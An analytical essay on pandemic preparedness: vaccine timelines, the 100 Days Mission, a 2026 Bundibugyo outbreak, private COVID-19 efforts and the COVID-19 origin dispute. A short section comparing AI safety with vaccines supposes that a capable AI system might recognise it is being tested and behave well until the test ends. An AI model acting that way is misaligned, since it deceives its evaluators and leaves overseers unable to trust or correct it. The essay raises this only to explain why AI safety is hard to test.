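An uncontrolled outbreak can infect most people before a vaccine arrives. An outbreak that began with 100 infections and doubled every three days would reach all 8 billion people in about 79 days, after a little over 26 doublings. On day 49 it would have infected about 8 million people, or one in a thousand, and many governments might still be debating whether to act. Thirty days later it would have infected everyone. Real outbreaks slow down as the virus runs out of people to infect, so this calculation overstates growth in the last few weeks, but a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would still be too late for most people.

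Slowing the spread changes this a lot. The table shows how many people the same outbreak would have infected by day 100 and by day 331, when the first COVID-19 vaccine dose was given outside a trial.

| Infections double every | Infected by day 100 | Infected by day 331 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | everyone | everyone |
| 7 days | 2 million | everyone |
| 14 days | 14,000 | 1.3 billion |
| 20 days | 3,200 | 9.6 million |
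| 30 days | 1,000 | 210,000 |

To keep infections below 1% of humanity until day 100, governments would have to lengthen the doubling time from three days to just over five, and to do so until day 331, to about 17. Faster vaccines therefore make the other measures much easier, because restrictions can be looser and end sooner. But vaccines don't replace those measures, since in the fastest outbreak, cutting the wait for a vaccine from 331 days to 100 saves nobody.

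Even these figures overstate how much vaccines would help. The count starts when somebody recognises the disease, and by then it may have infected many more than 100 people. After authorisation, manufacturers have to make billions of doses, health workers have to deliver them, and the body needs time to respond. If most people were protected only by day 200, the doubling time would have to be about ten days.

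### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to have safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Modellers estimate that vaccines on that schedule would have saved more than 8 million lives during COVID-19, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. That number deserves some caution, partly because CEPI cited it while asking for money. It is also larger than the 6.4 million deaths that Watson's model implies before the first dose, so many of the 8 million must be people who died in 2021. The estimate therefore depends on making and distributing doses sooner, as well as developing the vaccines sooner.

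The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), an independent body, tracks progress towards the target. Its fifth annual report, published on 27 January 2026, found the target "not yet achievable in many areas", according to ANRS's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission*. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) reports that research funding has fallen for most diseases, fewer treatments are in development, and most vaccine and drug candidates stall after the first small trial. Funding for platforms held up better, but most of it came from the US government. IPPS is due to close in March 2027, according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders.

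That reliance on one government became a problem in 2025, when the United States cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu in humans. CEPI stepped in that December with $54.3 million for late-stage development, less than 8% of the cancelled amount. Richard Hatchett, who runs CEPI, said he was worried about the politicisation of vaccine policy under a health secretary who has long promoted anti-vaccine views, but he expected Washington to remain a strong partner. The State Department has since helped to fund CEPI's work on Ebola. Still, the cancellation cut funding for a technology that had just worked against COVID-19, and for a flu vaccine that would be an obvious thing to have before the next pandemic.

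CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 costs $3.6 billion, and CEPI had $1.1 billion of that when it launched the plan in February 2026, according to Premium Times' *CEPI seeks $2.5bn to prevent future pandemic devastation*. In September, Norway and Britain together promised up to $240 million, about a tenth of the $2.5 billion gap. The whole gap is about 3% of what the world spent on COVID-19 vaccines in two years.

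### A test in 2026

A real outbreak has since tested the mission. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks. It has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. In an interview with Chironda (2026), *Epidemic Coalition Focuses on Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine*, Hatchett explained that no approved vaccine existed because only two of around 50 known Ebola outbreaks had involved Bundibugyo and funders had concentrated on the more common type.

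The early steps were very fast. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, write that CEPI funded three vaccine projects within two weeks of the emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India needed 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of a vaccine that Oxford University had designed on the same platform as its COVID-19 vaccine. Volunteers received the first doses 80 days after the first reported case. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI and have reason to stress its successes, but the dates can be checked.

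The later steps were slow. On day 100 there was no approved vaccine, and CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep the large trials on schedule. A large trial of the vaccine already licensed against the more common type of Ebola began in October, and the Oxford vaccine joined it on 30 November, 199 days after the outbreak was declared, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then officials had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. First results are due in January 2027, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, has applied at least one lesson of 2020 by buying 1.5 million doses before knowing whether the vaccine works.

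The outbreak also shows how much the other measures matter. Early on, confirmed cases doubled in ten days. At that rate, the 1,759 cases confirmed by 10 July would have grown to about 35 million by the end of November, more than the population of the affected region. Instead, cases have risen by nearly 70 a day since early August, a little below the 75 to 100 a day that allAfrica's *Can a Vaccine Built for One Ebola Virus Stop Another?* (2026) reported that month. Conflict hides some cases, so the true curve may be worse. But contact tracing and patient isolation, even when patchy and carried out among armed militias, seem to have stopped the exponential growth without a proven vaccine.

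Ebola spreads through close contact with people who are visibly ill, which makes it far easier to slow than an airborne virus. Its virus family is also well studied, and a vaccine against a close relative is already licensed. Even with that groundwork, 199 days is a worryingly long time for a vaccine designed against the virus to reach a large trial. A vaccine for a wholly unfamiliar disease would probably take longer.

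### What this means for priorities

The vaccines make biosecurity look more tractable, because governments spent a known sum and got a large, measurable result. They also make it slightly less important, because a world with proven vaccine platforms is safer than the one Ord described in 2019. Effective altruists multiply tractability by importance, so the net effect on biosecurity's priority depends on which changed more.

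Somebody in 2019 might have accepted Ord's 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and thought a certain sum would remove 1% of that risk. If the vaccines convinced them that the same sum would remove 2%, but that the risk had fallen by a quarter, to 1 in 40, the money would now do one and a half times as much good. The risk would have to halve to cancel the whole gain. Ord restated his 1 in 30 after the pandemic, so on his view any fall was too small to cancel much of it.

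It is harder to say whether tractability doubled or rose by a tenth. The $79.4 billion is a poor guide to what the next dollar would do, because most of it came from governments in the middle of an emergency, when they would pay almost anything. A charity cannot write purchase contracts on that scale, although private donors did speed up some vaccines and trials. Before a pandemic, a funder can pay for preparation, such as research on neglected families of viruses, trial sites that are ready to start, and factories that can switch products. The evidence that such preparation helps is indirect. The Bundibugyo response suggests that it shortens the first 80 days, but has not yet shown that it shortens the rest.

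The evidence also weakens as the pandemics get worse. Scientists already knew a good deal about coronaviruses, and the vaccines worked on the first serious attempt. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of well-funded research. Someone trying to cause mass death would have good reason to choose a disease that medicine handles badly, and the success of the COVID-19 vaccines is little evidence that we could stop one. Vaccines would still be valuable in a catastrophe that medicine could respond to, and the same factories and trial networks would help there. Longtermists should probably raise their estimate of biosecurity's tractability, but by less than the speed of the vaccines alone would suggest.

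The cancelled bird flu contract is another reason to give the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines less weight as evidence that pandemic defence is tractable. A defence that depends on public funding can weaken after one change of government, so some of the capacity gained in 2020 may be gone by 2030.

### Does AI safety have anything like a vaccine?

No AI safety method has a record like that of the COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, look for hidden flaws in them and monitor their behaviour, all of which helps with today's problems. But nobody has shown that any of these methods would control a system much more capable than people, and the danger of failing to control such a system is what Ord's estimate is based on.

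A vaccine can be tested in ways that are hard to reproduce for methods of controlling AI. Researchers can give it to half of the volunteers and compare the two groups, and if the trial fails, they lose money and time but can run another. If a method for controlling a very powerful AI fails the first time it matters, there may be no second chance. Tests on weaker systems are useful only if stronger ones behave in the same way. A virus can mutate, but it cannot recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, as a sufficiently capable AI system might.

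Ord has suggested something closer to a countermeasure. He pointed out in his 2024 lecture that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he worried about when he wrote *The Precipice*, do not inherently pursue goals. Companies might therefore build a very capable system that is not an agent, meaning that it does not plan and act by itself, and use it to work on making agents safe. Or governments might outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of other AI systems. Companies have since put enormous effort into turning language models into agents, which makes a ban look less likely. Using a non-agent system for safety work is still possible, but the system would have to be trustworthy, able to make progress on a problem that people have not solved, and ready before the agents it was meant to make safe.

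AI does have an advantage in distribution, where the vaccine effort went most wrong. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every user within hours, while most people in low-income countries were still waiting for a first dose a year into the vaccine rollout. But the company can do this only for copies it controls, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

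## What did small funders and private groups achieve during the pandemic?

Governments paid for most of the vaccine effort, but official bodies left many smaller jobs undone. Private groups took on some of them, often for a few million dollars or less. Longtermist funders also have far less money than governments, so these cases are some evidence of how much a small funder can do in biosecurity.

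### Fast Grants

In March 2020 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was too slow for a pandemic. They and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in ten days. The application took under half an hour, and scientists sent 4,000 in the first week, according to a *Nature* news item that the blogger plawiuk (2021) reposted. Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, reports that the first grants went out within 48 hours, while scientists typically wait hundreds of days to hear from the NIH. Donors including Jack Dorsey, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped raise more than $50 million. By January 2022 the money had gone to more than 260 projects, averaging about $190,000 each.

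The founders then surveyed the scientists they had funded. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. The best-known project was SalivaDirect, a spit test from Yale University, whose School of Public Health had not provided the money in time. The scientists' complaints about the government were plausible, since the press office at the University of California, Berkeley reported in May 2020 that the NIH had not yet funded any of the many COVID-19 proposals submitted by Berkeley researchers.

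The survey probably makes Fast Grants look better than it was, since recipients were answering people who had just funded them. It also doesn't measure how much the research mattered. Some of the money went to long shots, such as a vaccine against all coronaviruses, that were unlikely to help before the next pandemic. A better test would have checked how many rejected applicants did the work anyway. Fast Grants turned down at least 14 in every 15 applicants from the first week. Without Fast Grants, some useful projects would probably have waited months for federal money and others would never have started. But the NIH spends nearly $50 billion a year, about a thousand times the whole Fast Grants budget, so the programme could only fill gaps.

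### VaccinateCA

By mid-January 2021, California had reported using only 27% of its vaccine doses, which ranked it 49th among American states. Iowa Public Radio (2021) reported that month that the state's public health website had no links to vaccination sites or appointments. People were phoning dozens of clinics and pharmacies to find a dose while unused doses sat in freezers.

*The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022) is Patrick McKenzie's account of a volunteer effort to find COVID-19 vaccine doses. McKenzie, an American technologist living in Japan, suggested on Twitter that somebody build a website, and volunteers started that night. Their main discovery was that pharmacists would tell any caller whether they had the vaccine and who could get it. On the first day, more than 70 volunteers made about 125 calls and found 24 places with doses. A call centre in Mexico then worked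 unpaid for a few weeks, bringing the total to over 500 calls a day.

Some of the calls exposed mistakes that nobody else had noticed. A pharmacist in San Bernardino told a caller to book through the county's website, and the caller pointed out that the website did not list that pharmacy chain. Its 13 branches in the county had doses but no appointments. The county fixed the error within about half an hour, and McKenzie estimates that the correction put more than 500 doses to use.

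Most of the effect came through Google, which began using the group's data on 2 March. Google had reliable information on 127 vaccination sites in California before then and about 5,000 afterwards. By late May the group was tracking more than 75,000 locations across the United States. It did this with about $1.2 million and a lot of unpaid work. McKenzie spent roughly half his time looking for money.

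McKenzie estimated that early in the rollout, giving someone a dose one day sooner saved 0.0001 lives on average, so it took 10,000 "dose-days" to save one life. He believes the Google partnership was worth many millions of dose-days, which comes to at least several hundred lives. He claims many thousands in his essay, but gives a lower figure of probably a few thousand in a later episode of his podcast Complex Systems, *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*. Saving 3,000 lives would take 30 million dose-days, or the equivalent of three million people getting vaccinated ten days earlier.

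That is possible but looks high. The first doses in a community do by far the most good because they should go to the oldest people, as McKenzie himself points out, and many of those people had already had a dose when Google started using the data. Finding a patient for a dose that would have stayed in the freezer was a clear gain, but if somebody else would have taken it the same afternoon, VaccinateCA mostly changed who got it. Even if VaccinateCA saved only 100 lives, the cost in donations was $12,000 a life, which is within the range for the vaccines themselves.

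The state and federal governments were building their own systems, but these were slower and less accurate than VaccinateCA. thezvi, in *Key Mostly Outward-Facing Facts From the Story of VaccinateCA*, explains that California's system listed where doses should be according to its records, while VaccinateCA's volunteers asked the people who had them. President Biden announced the federal website on 4 May, but McKenzie says it left out about half of the country's doses. By June funders thought the problem was over and redirected promised grants, and VaccinateCA let its staff go about two months before its planned end.

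### The COVID Tracking Project

National statistics had a similar gap a year earlier. In March 2020 the US government was not publishing a full count of tests and cases by state. Two journalists at *The Atlantic* and the data scientist Jeff Hammerbacher were compiling separate counts, which they combined to form the COVID Tracking Project. They meant to fill in for a few weeks. CJR's *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone* quotes Erin Kissane, the project's managing editor, as hoping daily that the CDC would "put us out of business".

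The COVID Tracking Project spent a year gathering daily figures on tests and patients from every state, five territories and Washington, D.C. More than 400 people contributed, some of them for over 300 shifts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why COVID Tracking Project will stop reporting data March 7*. *The Atlantic* provided administrative support and foundations gave money, according to the Online Archive of California's *COVID Tracking Project records*. The CDC released its first state-by-state dashboard in May 2020, and the project stopped collecting data in March 2021 because official data had improved.

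Without the COVID Tracking Project, the public would have had no good national count for about the first two months, and a less careful one after that. Nobody can say how many lives the count saved, since it helped only if somebody acted on it. Alexis Madrigal, one of the founders, said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Why A Major COVID-19 Tracking Project Is Shutting Down* (2021) that the work had always belonged with the federal government rather than volunteers.

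### Efforts that came too late

1Day Sooner, a group founded in April 2020, campaigned for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Because researchers don't have to wait for volunteers to fall ill by chance, such a trial could produce results sooner and with far fewer people. Nearly 40,000 people signed up as possible volunteers, according to 1Day Sooner's *Mission, Goals & Principles*. The campaign also drew a lot of attention to the idea, which many people found shocking because there was no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill.

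Britain ran a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus. Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* describes one volunteer travelling to Imperial College London to prepare for the trial in early January 2021, when Britain had already been vaccinating people for a month. *A new day for human challenge trials?* (Rohrig and Eyal, 2022) reports that the researchers published their results on 31 March 2022. They had given 36 people aged 18 to 30 a low dose of the virus, and 53% became infected. The trial showed in detail how an infection develops, with the amount of virus peaking after about five days, but it did not speed up the first vaccines.

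The campaign may not have made much difference to whether the trial happened. *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection* (O'Hare, 2022) lists the government's Vaccine Taskforce and health department among Imperial's partners, and a researcher at Imperial had been infecting volunteers with flu for more than a decade. COVID-19 was also so widespread that ordinary vaccine trials could produce results quickly, which left a challenge trial less time to save. Challenge trials would help more against a disease that spreads in short, scattered outbreaks. Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* (2025) reports that sceptics still doubt such trials are worth the risk.

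Another project failed for lack of $100,000. *How we failed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a COVID-19 forecasting group whose dashboard had influenced policy in the first wave. According to the post, the group then wanted to hire superforecasters and found a large funder from outside effective altruism, but Oxford University could not accept the money in a way that let the group hire in time. The group tried to take the money through a charity instead, but the funder could not pay a charity it had not vetted, and vetting would have taken too long for such a small sum. No effective altruist funder stepped in. The post argues that the project had done more good than any COVID-19 project that Open Philanthropy funded. Its writer is not neutral, but the account of the delay is very believable.

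Some of Open Philanthropy's own COVID-19 spending was aimed beyond the immediate emergency. Open Philanthropy says it recommended $2.3 million for the drug company Exscientia to study treatments for pandemic flu and COVID-19 that switch on the interferon response, one of the body's general defences against viruses. Because such a drug works on the patient's defences, it might also help against a new virus. New drugs usually take years to develop, so the grant makes more sense as preparation than as emergency relief. It is therefore hard to compare with VaccinateCA, whose results were visible within days.

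### A fast public effort

The RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on hospital patients, was one of the best bargains of the pandemic, and the British state funded it. Two public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, provided £2.1 million after a call for proposals in early February 2020, according to UKRI's *Two years on*. The researchers finished a draft of the trial plan on 10 March, according to a case study for REF, Britain's assessment of university research. The first patient joined on 19 March, according to the University of Oxford, before Fast Grants had opened for applications.

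Three months later the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that most hospitals already had, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. It also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, did not help. UKRI cites an estimate that dexamethasone saved a million lives worldwide in the next nine months, including 22,000 in the UK.

The worldwide estimate of a million lives saved is probably too high. Dexamethasone prevents roughly a sixth to a fifth of deaths in hospital, so to save a million people, doctors would have had to give it to every patient in a group where five or six million would otherwise have died. WHO's figures imply four to five million excess deaths in all of 2020, and many of those people never reached a hospital. But even if the drug saved only 100,000 people, the trial's public funding came to £21 per life saved.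 Counting only British lives, it was about £95. These figures are very low, though they leave out the time of the hospital staff who ran the trial.

The RECOVERY trial was fast because much of what it needed already existed. One of its leaders, Peter Horby, had worked with Chinese colleagues on the first COVID-19 drug trials in January and February. The National Health Service gave the researchers access to large numbers of patients, and they kept the procedure simple enough for busy hospitals. Other countries found the trial hard to copy (Stokel-Walker 2021, *On the road to Recovery*). So speed does not depend on private money. The British state was late to lock down, but RECOVERY seems to have moved faster because a few scientists could start a trial without waiting for the cabinet to agree.

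### Were longtermists' biosecurity groups ahead of events?

John Halstead, an effective altruist researcher, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how the biosecurity groups that the movement had funded before 2020 performed during the pandemic. Most of the replies concerned the Center for Health Security, which had received Open Philanthropy's first large biosecurity grant.

The Center had been right on the main point, that a severe pandemic could happen and countries were not ready. In 2018 it listed a form of mRNA vaccine among about 15 technologies that could help against the worst outbreaks. According to a former Open Philanthropy employee, the Center's director called in January 2020 for an all-out effort to make protective equipment. The former employee admitted that he was biased because he had worked at Open Philanthropy when it first funded the Center.

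The Center did worse on specific advice. On 28 February 2020, one of its scholars said in a lecture that no country could contain the virus and that the public would be going overboard by wearing masks. An adviser to donors recalled that in early March the Center's experts were recommending against home-made masks and still not discouraging travel. They reversed their advice on masks within the month. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which the Center helped to produce with Open Philanthropy's money, also gave countries credit for avoiding travel restrictions. Experts widely agreed with this at the time, but New Zealand and Vietnam soon showed that early border controls could keep outbreaks small enough to stop.

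Defenders replied that the right comparison was with other organisations that advise governments, most of which made the same mistakes. This is partly fair, but if an independent group is funded to challenge a mistaken consensus, sharing that consensus is a failure even if everyone else shared it too. Critics pointed out that plenty of amateurs were wearing masks by the first week of March. Some were effective altruists, and many in the movement took this as proof of their good judgement. The comparison with amateurs is unfair to the experts, though, because people remember the amateurs who turned out to be right, and amateurs don't have to give advice that a whole country can follow while hospitals are short of masks.

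Biosecurity was less prominent in effective altruists' giving than in their reading lists. By early 2020 Open Philanthropy had spent less than $100 million on biosecurity over five years, and other effective altruists had given very little. By December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to longtermist projects, had made five grants for work on pandemics, worth $114,000 in total, and had given about 19 times as much to AI. A list of donations reported by members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a share of their income to charity, included only two dedicated biosecurity organisations among its top 100. Together they had received $507,000, under half a percent of the total, and nearly half of the $507,000 came from one donor and went to what appears to be a company.

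Small donors may have reasonably left biosecurity to Open Philanthropy because they thought a large funder with expert staff would choose better. A researcher who had worked on laboratory safety since 2017 said that nearly everyone important in the field could already get funding and that the shortage was of people. He also argued that longtermists would probably have been right to concentrate on existential risks even if they had known COVID-19 was coming. That position is consistent, but it makes it harder to claim credit for predicting COVID-19.

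The movement also had a chance to act after the pandemic started. One writer described asking some of its leaders to imagine that in May 2020 they knew the vaccines would work, and that $4 billion spent on factories would provide enough for the whole world by December. Asked whether they would pay, the leaders emphatically said no. Somebody about to join Open Philanthropy replied that he would want it to pay. The thought experiment left out two problems, since nobody knew in May which vaccines would work and the factories would probably have cost several times as much. If factories costing $4 billion had saved a million lives, the cost would have been $4,000 per life, which is hard to turn down for anyone who cares about people alive now.

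### What a funder can take from this

Most of the case for Fast Grants and VaccinateCA comes from the people who ran them. Their accounts may be right, but groups that achieved nothing seldom publish long essays about it, so the typical private effort probably did much worse than the famous ones. *How we failed* is a rare exception, and its writer had an earlier success to point to.

The successes also depended on much larger public spending. Fast Grants and VaccinateCA together raised about $51 million, while the world spent some 1,500 times as much on vaccines in 2020 and 2021. VaccinateCA could only locate doses because governments had bought them. Fixing the last step of an expensive programme can bring a huge return, but only a few such opportunities exist at any time.

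These opportunities are also much easier to find during a crisis. In January 2021 anyone could see that doses were sitting in freezers, skilled people would work through the night for free, and the volunteers knew by the next day whether their idea worked. A funder in 2019 had none of these advantages, so a very good return on $1.2 million during a pandemic is weak evidence of what the same sum would do in a quiet year.

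Between pandemics, a funder can prepare to move quickly by holding some money in reserve, having people ready who can approve a grant in days, and working with a charity that has already been vetted. The forecasting group needed little more than this. Ethics committees could also agree in advance when they would allow a challenge trial. None of this would cost much, and most of the reserve could stay invested until a pandemic came.

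This makes the private successes of 2020 and 2021 a better argument for a modest emergency fund than for moving a large yearly budget from AI to biosecurity. Someone who shares Ord's worries about AI would not want to hold most of their AI money in reserve for an emergency, because research on controlling a very capable system has to be finished before anybody builds one. Outsiders might still be useful in a smaller AI emergency, for instance by keeping a public record of incidents, as the COVID Tracking Project did for cases. But a few companies would probably hold the key facts, and they have less reason than a pharmacist to answer a stranger's questions.

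These cases also come from a pandemic in which society kept working. VaccinateCA relied on pharmacists being at work, and RECOVERY relied on hospitals that could still enrol patients. If a disease killed one in eight of the people it infected, many of those workers might stay at home. A funder worried about that kind of pandemic would do better to buy protective equipment for them beforehand.

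## What did the dispute over COVID-19's origin show about scientists judging risks from their own field?

Preparing for the next pandemic depends partly on knowing how likely it is to come from a laboratory. Virologists know the most about this, but they have a stake in the answer, because proof that research caused COVID-19 would bring blame, lost funding and strict new rules to their field. How they handled the question in early 2020 is therefore some evidence of how well people judge risks they help create.

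There are two main accounts of how COVID-19 began. In the natural-origin account, the virus spread to people from bats, perhaps through another animal sold for food or fur. In the research-related account, a scientist caught it while collecting samples or working in a laboratory. This account doesn't require that anyone altered the virus, since the scientist could have caught a wild one.

### The market

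Many of the earliest known patients had worked at or visited the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Two 2022 studies in *Science* strengthened the evidence that the pandemic began there. One found that the homes of patients from December 2019 clustered around the market, even for patients with no known link to it. The other found two lineages of the virus among early genomes and concluded that it had probably spread from animals to people at least twice. Two separate laboratory accidents that both led to the same market would be a strange coincidence. Swabs from the market also contained the virus together with DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it.

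The evidence for a market origin has gaps. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, whereas scientists found infected market animals within months of the SARS outbreak of 2003. A crowded market could also have spread a virus that an infected person brought in, and doctors who knew about the market may have looked harder for patients near it. One introduction could have produced both lineages if the virus mutated while few people had it. The Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which advises the WHO, accepted that the market played a significant role in early spread. But in the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), it said it could not tell whether the first human infection happened there. China has not provided a proper investigation of the farms and traders that supplied the market.

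### The laboratories

The strongest argument for a research-related origin is that the outbreak began in Wuhan. Ebright (2024), a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic of risky virus research, made this argument in testimony to the US Senate. In 2019 the city's laboratories had the world's largest collection of bat coronaviruses related to SARS. They also had the genome of the closest relative of the COVID-19 virus that anyone had identified before the outbreak, which came from a mine where workers had died of a similar illness. Specialists had warned in 2015 and 2017 that some of the research in Wuhan could start a pandemic.

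The outbreak's start in Wuhan is evidence for a laboratory leak. If a natural outbreak were equally likely to start with anyone in China, the chance that it would start in Wuhan would be about 0.8%, the city's share of the population, whereas a leak from a Wuhan laboratory would nearly always start there. This comparison overstates the evidence for a leak, because the wildlife trade is not spread evenly and other Chinese cities also have virology laboratories that people would have blamed. The location of the first recognised cluster within Wuhan is evidence against a leak. An infected researcher could have started an outbreak anywhere in a city of 11 million people, but the cluster was at one of the few places that sold live wild animals. Each side has to dismiss the other's best evidence as a coincidence, and much of the dispute is about which coincidence is less likely.

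The virus from the mine is weaker evidence of a lab origin than it seems, because SAGO concluded that neither it nor a closer relative found in Laos in 2020 was similar enough to SARS-CoV-2 to be the pandemic's direct source.

A rejected 2018 grant application for a project called DEFUSE makes a laboratory accident more plausible because it shows what scientists wanted to do, but it doesn't show that they did it. The applicant was EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The project included laboratory work on altered bat coronaviruses, with the Wuhan institute as a partner. The funder turned it down, and the public learned of it only in 2021. Supporters of a laboratory origin argue that the scientists might have done some of the work anyway. SAGO examined reports that built on the proposal and found several misunderstandings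 and no new scientific data.

China has also withheld records that could help settle the matter. It refused WHO's request for staff health records and biosafety documents from the Wuhan laboratories. The international team that visited in 2021 received verbal assurances but did not inspect the laboratories. According to WHO (2025), China has also not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or more detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets.

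China's government would have reason to be secretive whether it was hiding a laboratory accident or avoiding blame for its wildlife trade, and the missing market data would be more useful for proving a natural origin. Its secrecy is therefore weak evidence of a leak, but a good reason to stay uncertain. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* notes that American intelligence agencies, which do not depend on China's permission, reported in 2023 that they had no direct evidence that the Wuhan Institute of Virology held the virus or a close enough ancestor before the pandemic.

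### Official positions

SAGO judged a natural origin the best-supported explanation, but said it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident without more information. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution. Not all its members agreed. Three asked not to appear as authors, a fourth resigned two weeks before publication, and one author objected to considering the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. In *COVID's origins*, a later summary in Nature, 23 of the original 27 members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source. Critics told IPS (2025) that SAGO's report added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found.

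American agencies are split over the origin of COVID-19. In a June 2023 report, the U.S. intelligence community attributed the split mostly to differences in how agencies weigh intelligence, scientific papers and the gaps in both. The most recent full account is a memo dated 17 January 2025. The government released it in June 2026 after a campaign group sued, as described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. A second release in November revealed the CIA's confidence level, according to Hart in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory account.

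| Who | Position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural origin more likely | Low in 2021; later changes partly secret |
| FBI | Research-related origin more likely | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
| WHO's advisory group, June 2025 | Natural origin best supported, laboratory accident not ruled out | None given |
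| White House, 2025 | Laboratory leak | Presented as fact |
| Chinese government, April 2025 | Frozen goods from abroad | Presented as fact |

The CIA's shift toward a lab origin for COVID-19 was not based on new intelligence, according to CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025). The article explains that the agency's "low confidence" in this conclusion means that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The Biden administration had asked for the review, and President Trump's new CIA director released it two days after being sworn in. The CIA still considers both a lab origin and a natural origin plausible.

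The agencies' positions are mostly different readings of the same limited evidence, so counting them as separate votes would be a mistake. The Department of Energy has no power to collect intelligence on the question and relies on other agencies. Hart also quotes an October 2023 memo in which the National Intelligence Council wrote "no specific action planned" beside the first two gaps on its own list.

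In June 2026 the departing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released hundreds of pages under the ODNI headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci ran the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases until 2022. In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) found that none of the documents identified an American-funded virus that became the pandemic virus. They did confirm the already publicly known fact that American money had reached coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute.

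### What experts think

Journalists often reported what "most scientists" thought about COVID-19's origin, but nobody had measured this until Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists from 47 countries for *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The idea for the survey came from John Halstead, who had also asked how effective altruism's biosecurity groups performed.

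On average, the experts gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research-related accident 21%. The median estimate for a natural origin was 90%, so a sceptical minority pulled the average down. One expert in five gave at least a 50% chance to something other than a natural origin. About half thought major gaps in knowledge remained, and only 12% thought the question needed no more research.

The survey was anonymous and left out countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China and Russia, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain the answers. Its main weakness is that only 15% of the 1,138 people invited took part. One reader of the LessWrong post *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak* suggested a better headline would be that 85% of experts were unwilling to answer. If non-respondents would have averaged 50%, the overall average would be 54%. There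 is no particular reason to expect that, since busy people ignore surveys on every subject, but the survey can't rule it out.

In the survey, virologists put the probability of a natural origin at 82% on average and epidemiologists put it at 72%. Virologists protecting their field could produce such a gap, but it was not statistically significant, and virologists may know more about how viruses evolve. Even the epidemiologists, who have less to lose, thought a natural origin was much more likely. This suggests that self-interest is not the main reason scientists favour the natural account. The survey also gives no support to people who treated the laboratory account as absurd, since respondents gave it about a one in five chance.

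### The Lancet letter

On 19 February 2020, seven weeks after the world heard of the disease, *The Lancet* published a letter in which 27 scientists supported their Chinese colleagues and condemned as conspiracy theories any suggestion that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. They declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, which had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology for years and had passed US funding to it. The letter did not disclose this.

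In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from Daszak, in which he said that neither he nor EcoHealth Alliance had received money from the Chinese state, and that American agencies had funded EcoHealth's work in China. That answers a charge that China was paying him, but the more serious worry was that an accident at the institute might have involved work his own organisation had supported.

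The signatories had an honourable motive too. Chinese doctors and scientists were sharing data during an emergency while strangers accused them of making a weapon. But the letter treated the claim that the virus was built as a weapon and the claim that it came from a laboratory accident as one conspiracy theory, and in February 2020 nobody had investigated whether there had been an accident.

### "Proximal Origin"

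On 17 March 2020, *Nature Medicine* published a more influential paper, "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", by Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut, Ian Lipkin, Edward Holmes and Robert Garry. They argued from the genome that nobody had constructed the virus in a laboratory. They went further and wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

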